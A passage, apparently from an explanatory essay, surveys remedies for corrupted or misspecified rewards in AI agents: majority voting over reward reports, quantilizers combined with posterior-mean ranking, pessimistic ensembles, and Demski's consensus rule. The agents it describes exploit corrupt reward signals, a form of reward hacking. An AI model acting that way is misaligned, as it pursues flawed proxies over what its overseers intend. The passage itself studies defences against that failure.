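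The Bayesian agent could do better with better evidence. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by hearing a story or watching a supervisor's actions. If the agent receives corrupt reports in at most two states, and receives reports on each reward in at least five, a majority vote always gives the right answer. An agent that can visit all the states can then learn the true reward in a finite expected time. The argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives the report. It applies to a faulty sensor in the shower, but not to a bias that every report shares, such as the raters' preference for a spurious feature.

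A designer can also combine the remedies: rank actions by their posterior mean, then quantilize. Taylor's limit still holds, whatever score produced the ranking. In the table, this agent averages 4.96 in the original problem, compared with 5. When its uncertainty doesn't cover one error, it averages 3.95 instead of −100. With 50 bad suspects, it averages 3.0, while an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer averages −47.5.

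The combined agent forgoes the large gain when the suspect action is truly worth 20, unless it can ask. It also needs everything that both remedies require, including a suitable D. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles worked best with a small KL penalty, which gives some indirect support for combining the approaches.

Demski describes another hybrid, a consensus rule under which a system makes a prediction only when its leading hypotheses agree closely. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good and the other 99 are corrupt, the good one can block every false prediction, even if the others coordinate. The corrupt ones can also block the good one at any time, which Demski finds concerning. If an agent acted only when its candidate utility functions agreed, one good function could likewise block every bad action, but corrupt functions could block good actions too.
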